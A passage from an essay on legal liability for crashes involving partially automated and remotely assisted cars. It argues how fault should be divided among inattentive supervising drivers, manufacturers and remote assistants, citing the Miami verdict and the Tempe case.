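This justifies keeping some, but not all, of the liability on the supervisor. The threat of punishment works best on choices, such as whether to pick up a phone or drive after drinking, and works poorly when attention fades over weeks without the driver noticing, as it did among the volunteers in the Volvo and Tesla trials. Drivers also have a strong reason to watch already, because they could die in a crash, so the threat of a fine adds little. The manufacturer can fit a better camera or restrict where the feature works, which the driver can't do, but it has less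 reason to spend money on either if it never pays for crashes caused by inattention.

Dividing the fault, as the Miami jury did, leaves both the driver and the manufacturer with something to lose. But the verdict comes years after the crash, and in most states dividing the fault this way only helps when the victim is someone other than the driver. Criminal law is cruder because a guilty verdict can't assign someone 67% of the fault, and in Tempe one person bore all the criminal liability.

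Remote assistants, who have seconds to judge a scene on a screen, are now the people most likely to end up in the same position. They already have a reason to be careful, because they can lose their certification. Prosecuting an assistant for a wrong answer would do little to improve later answers, but a company that has to pay for the mistake can change the procedure that allowed the car to move on the basis of a single answer.
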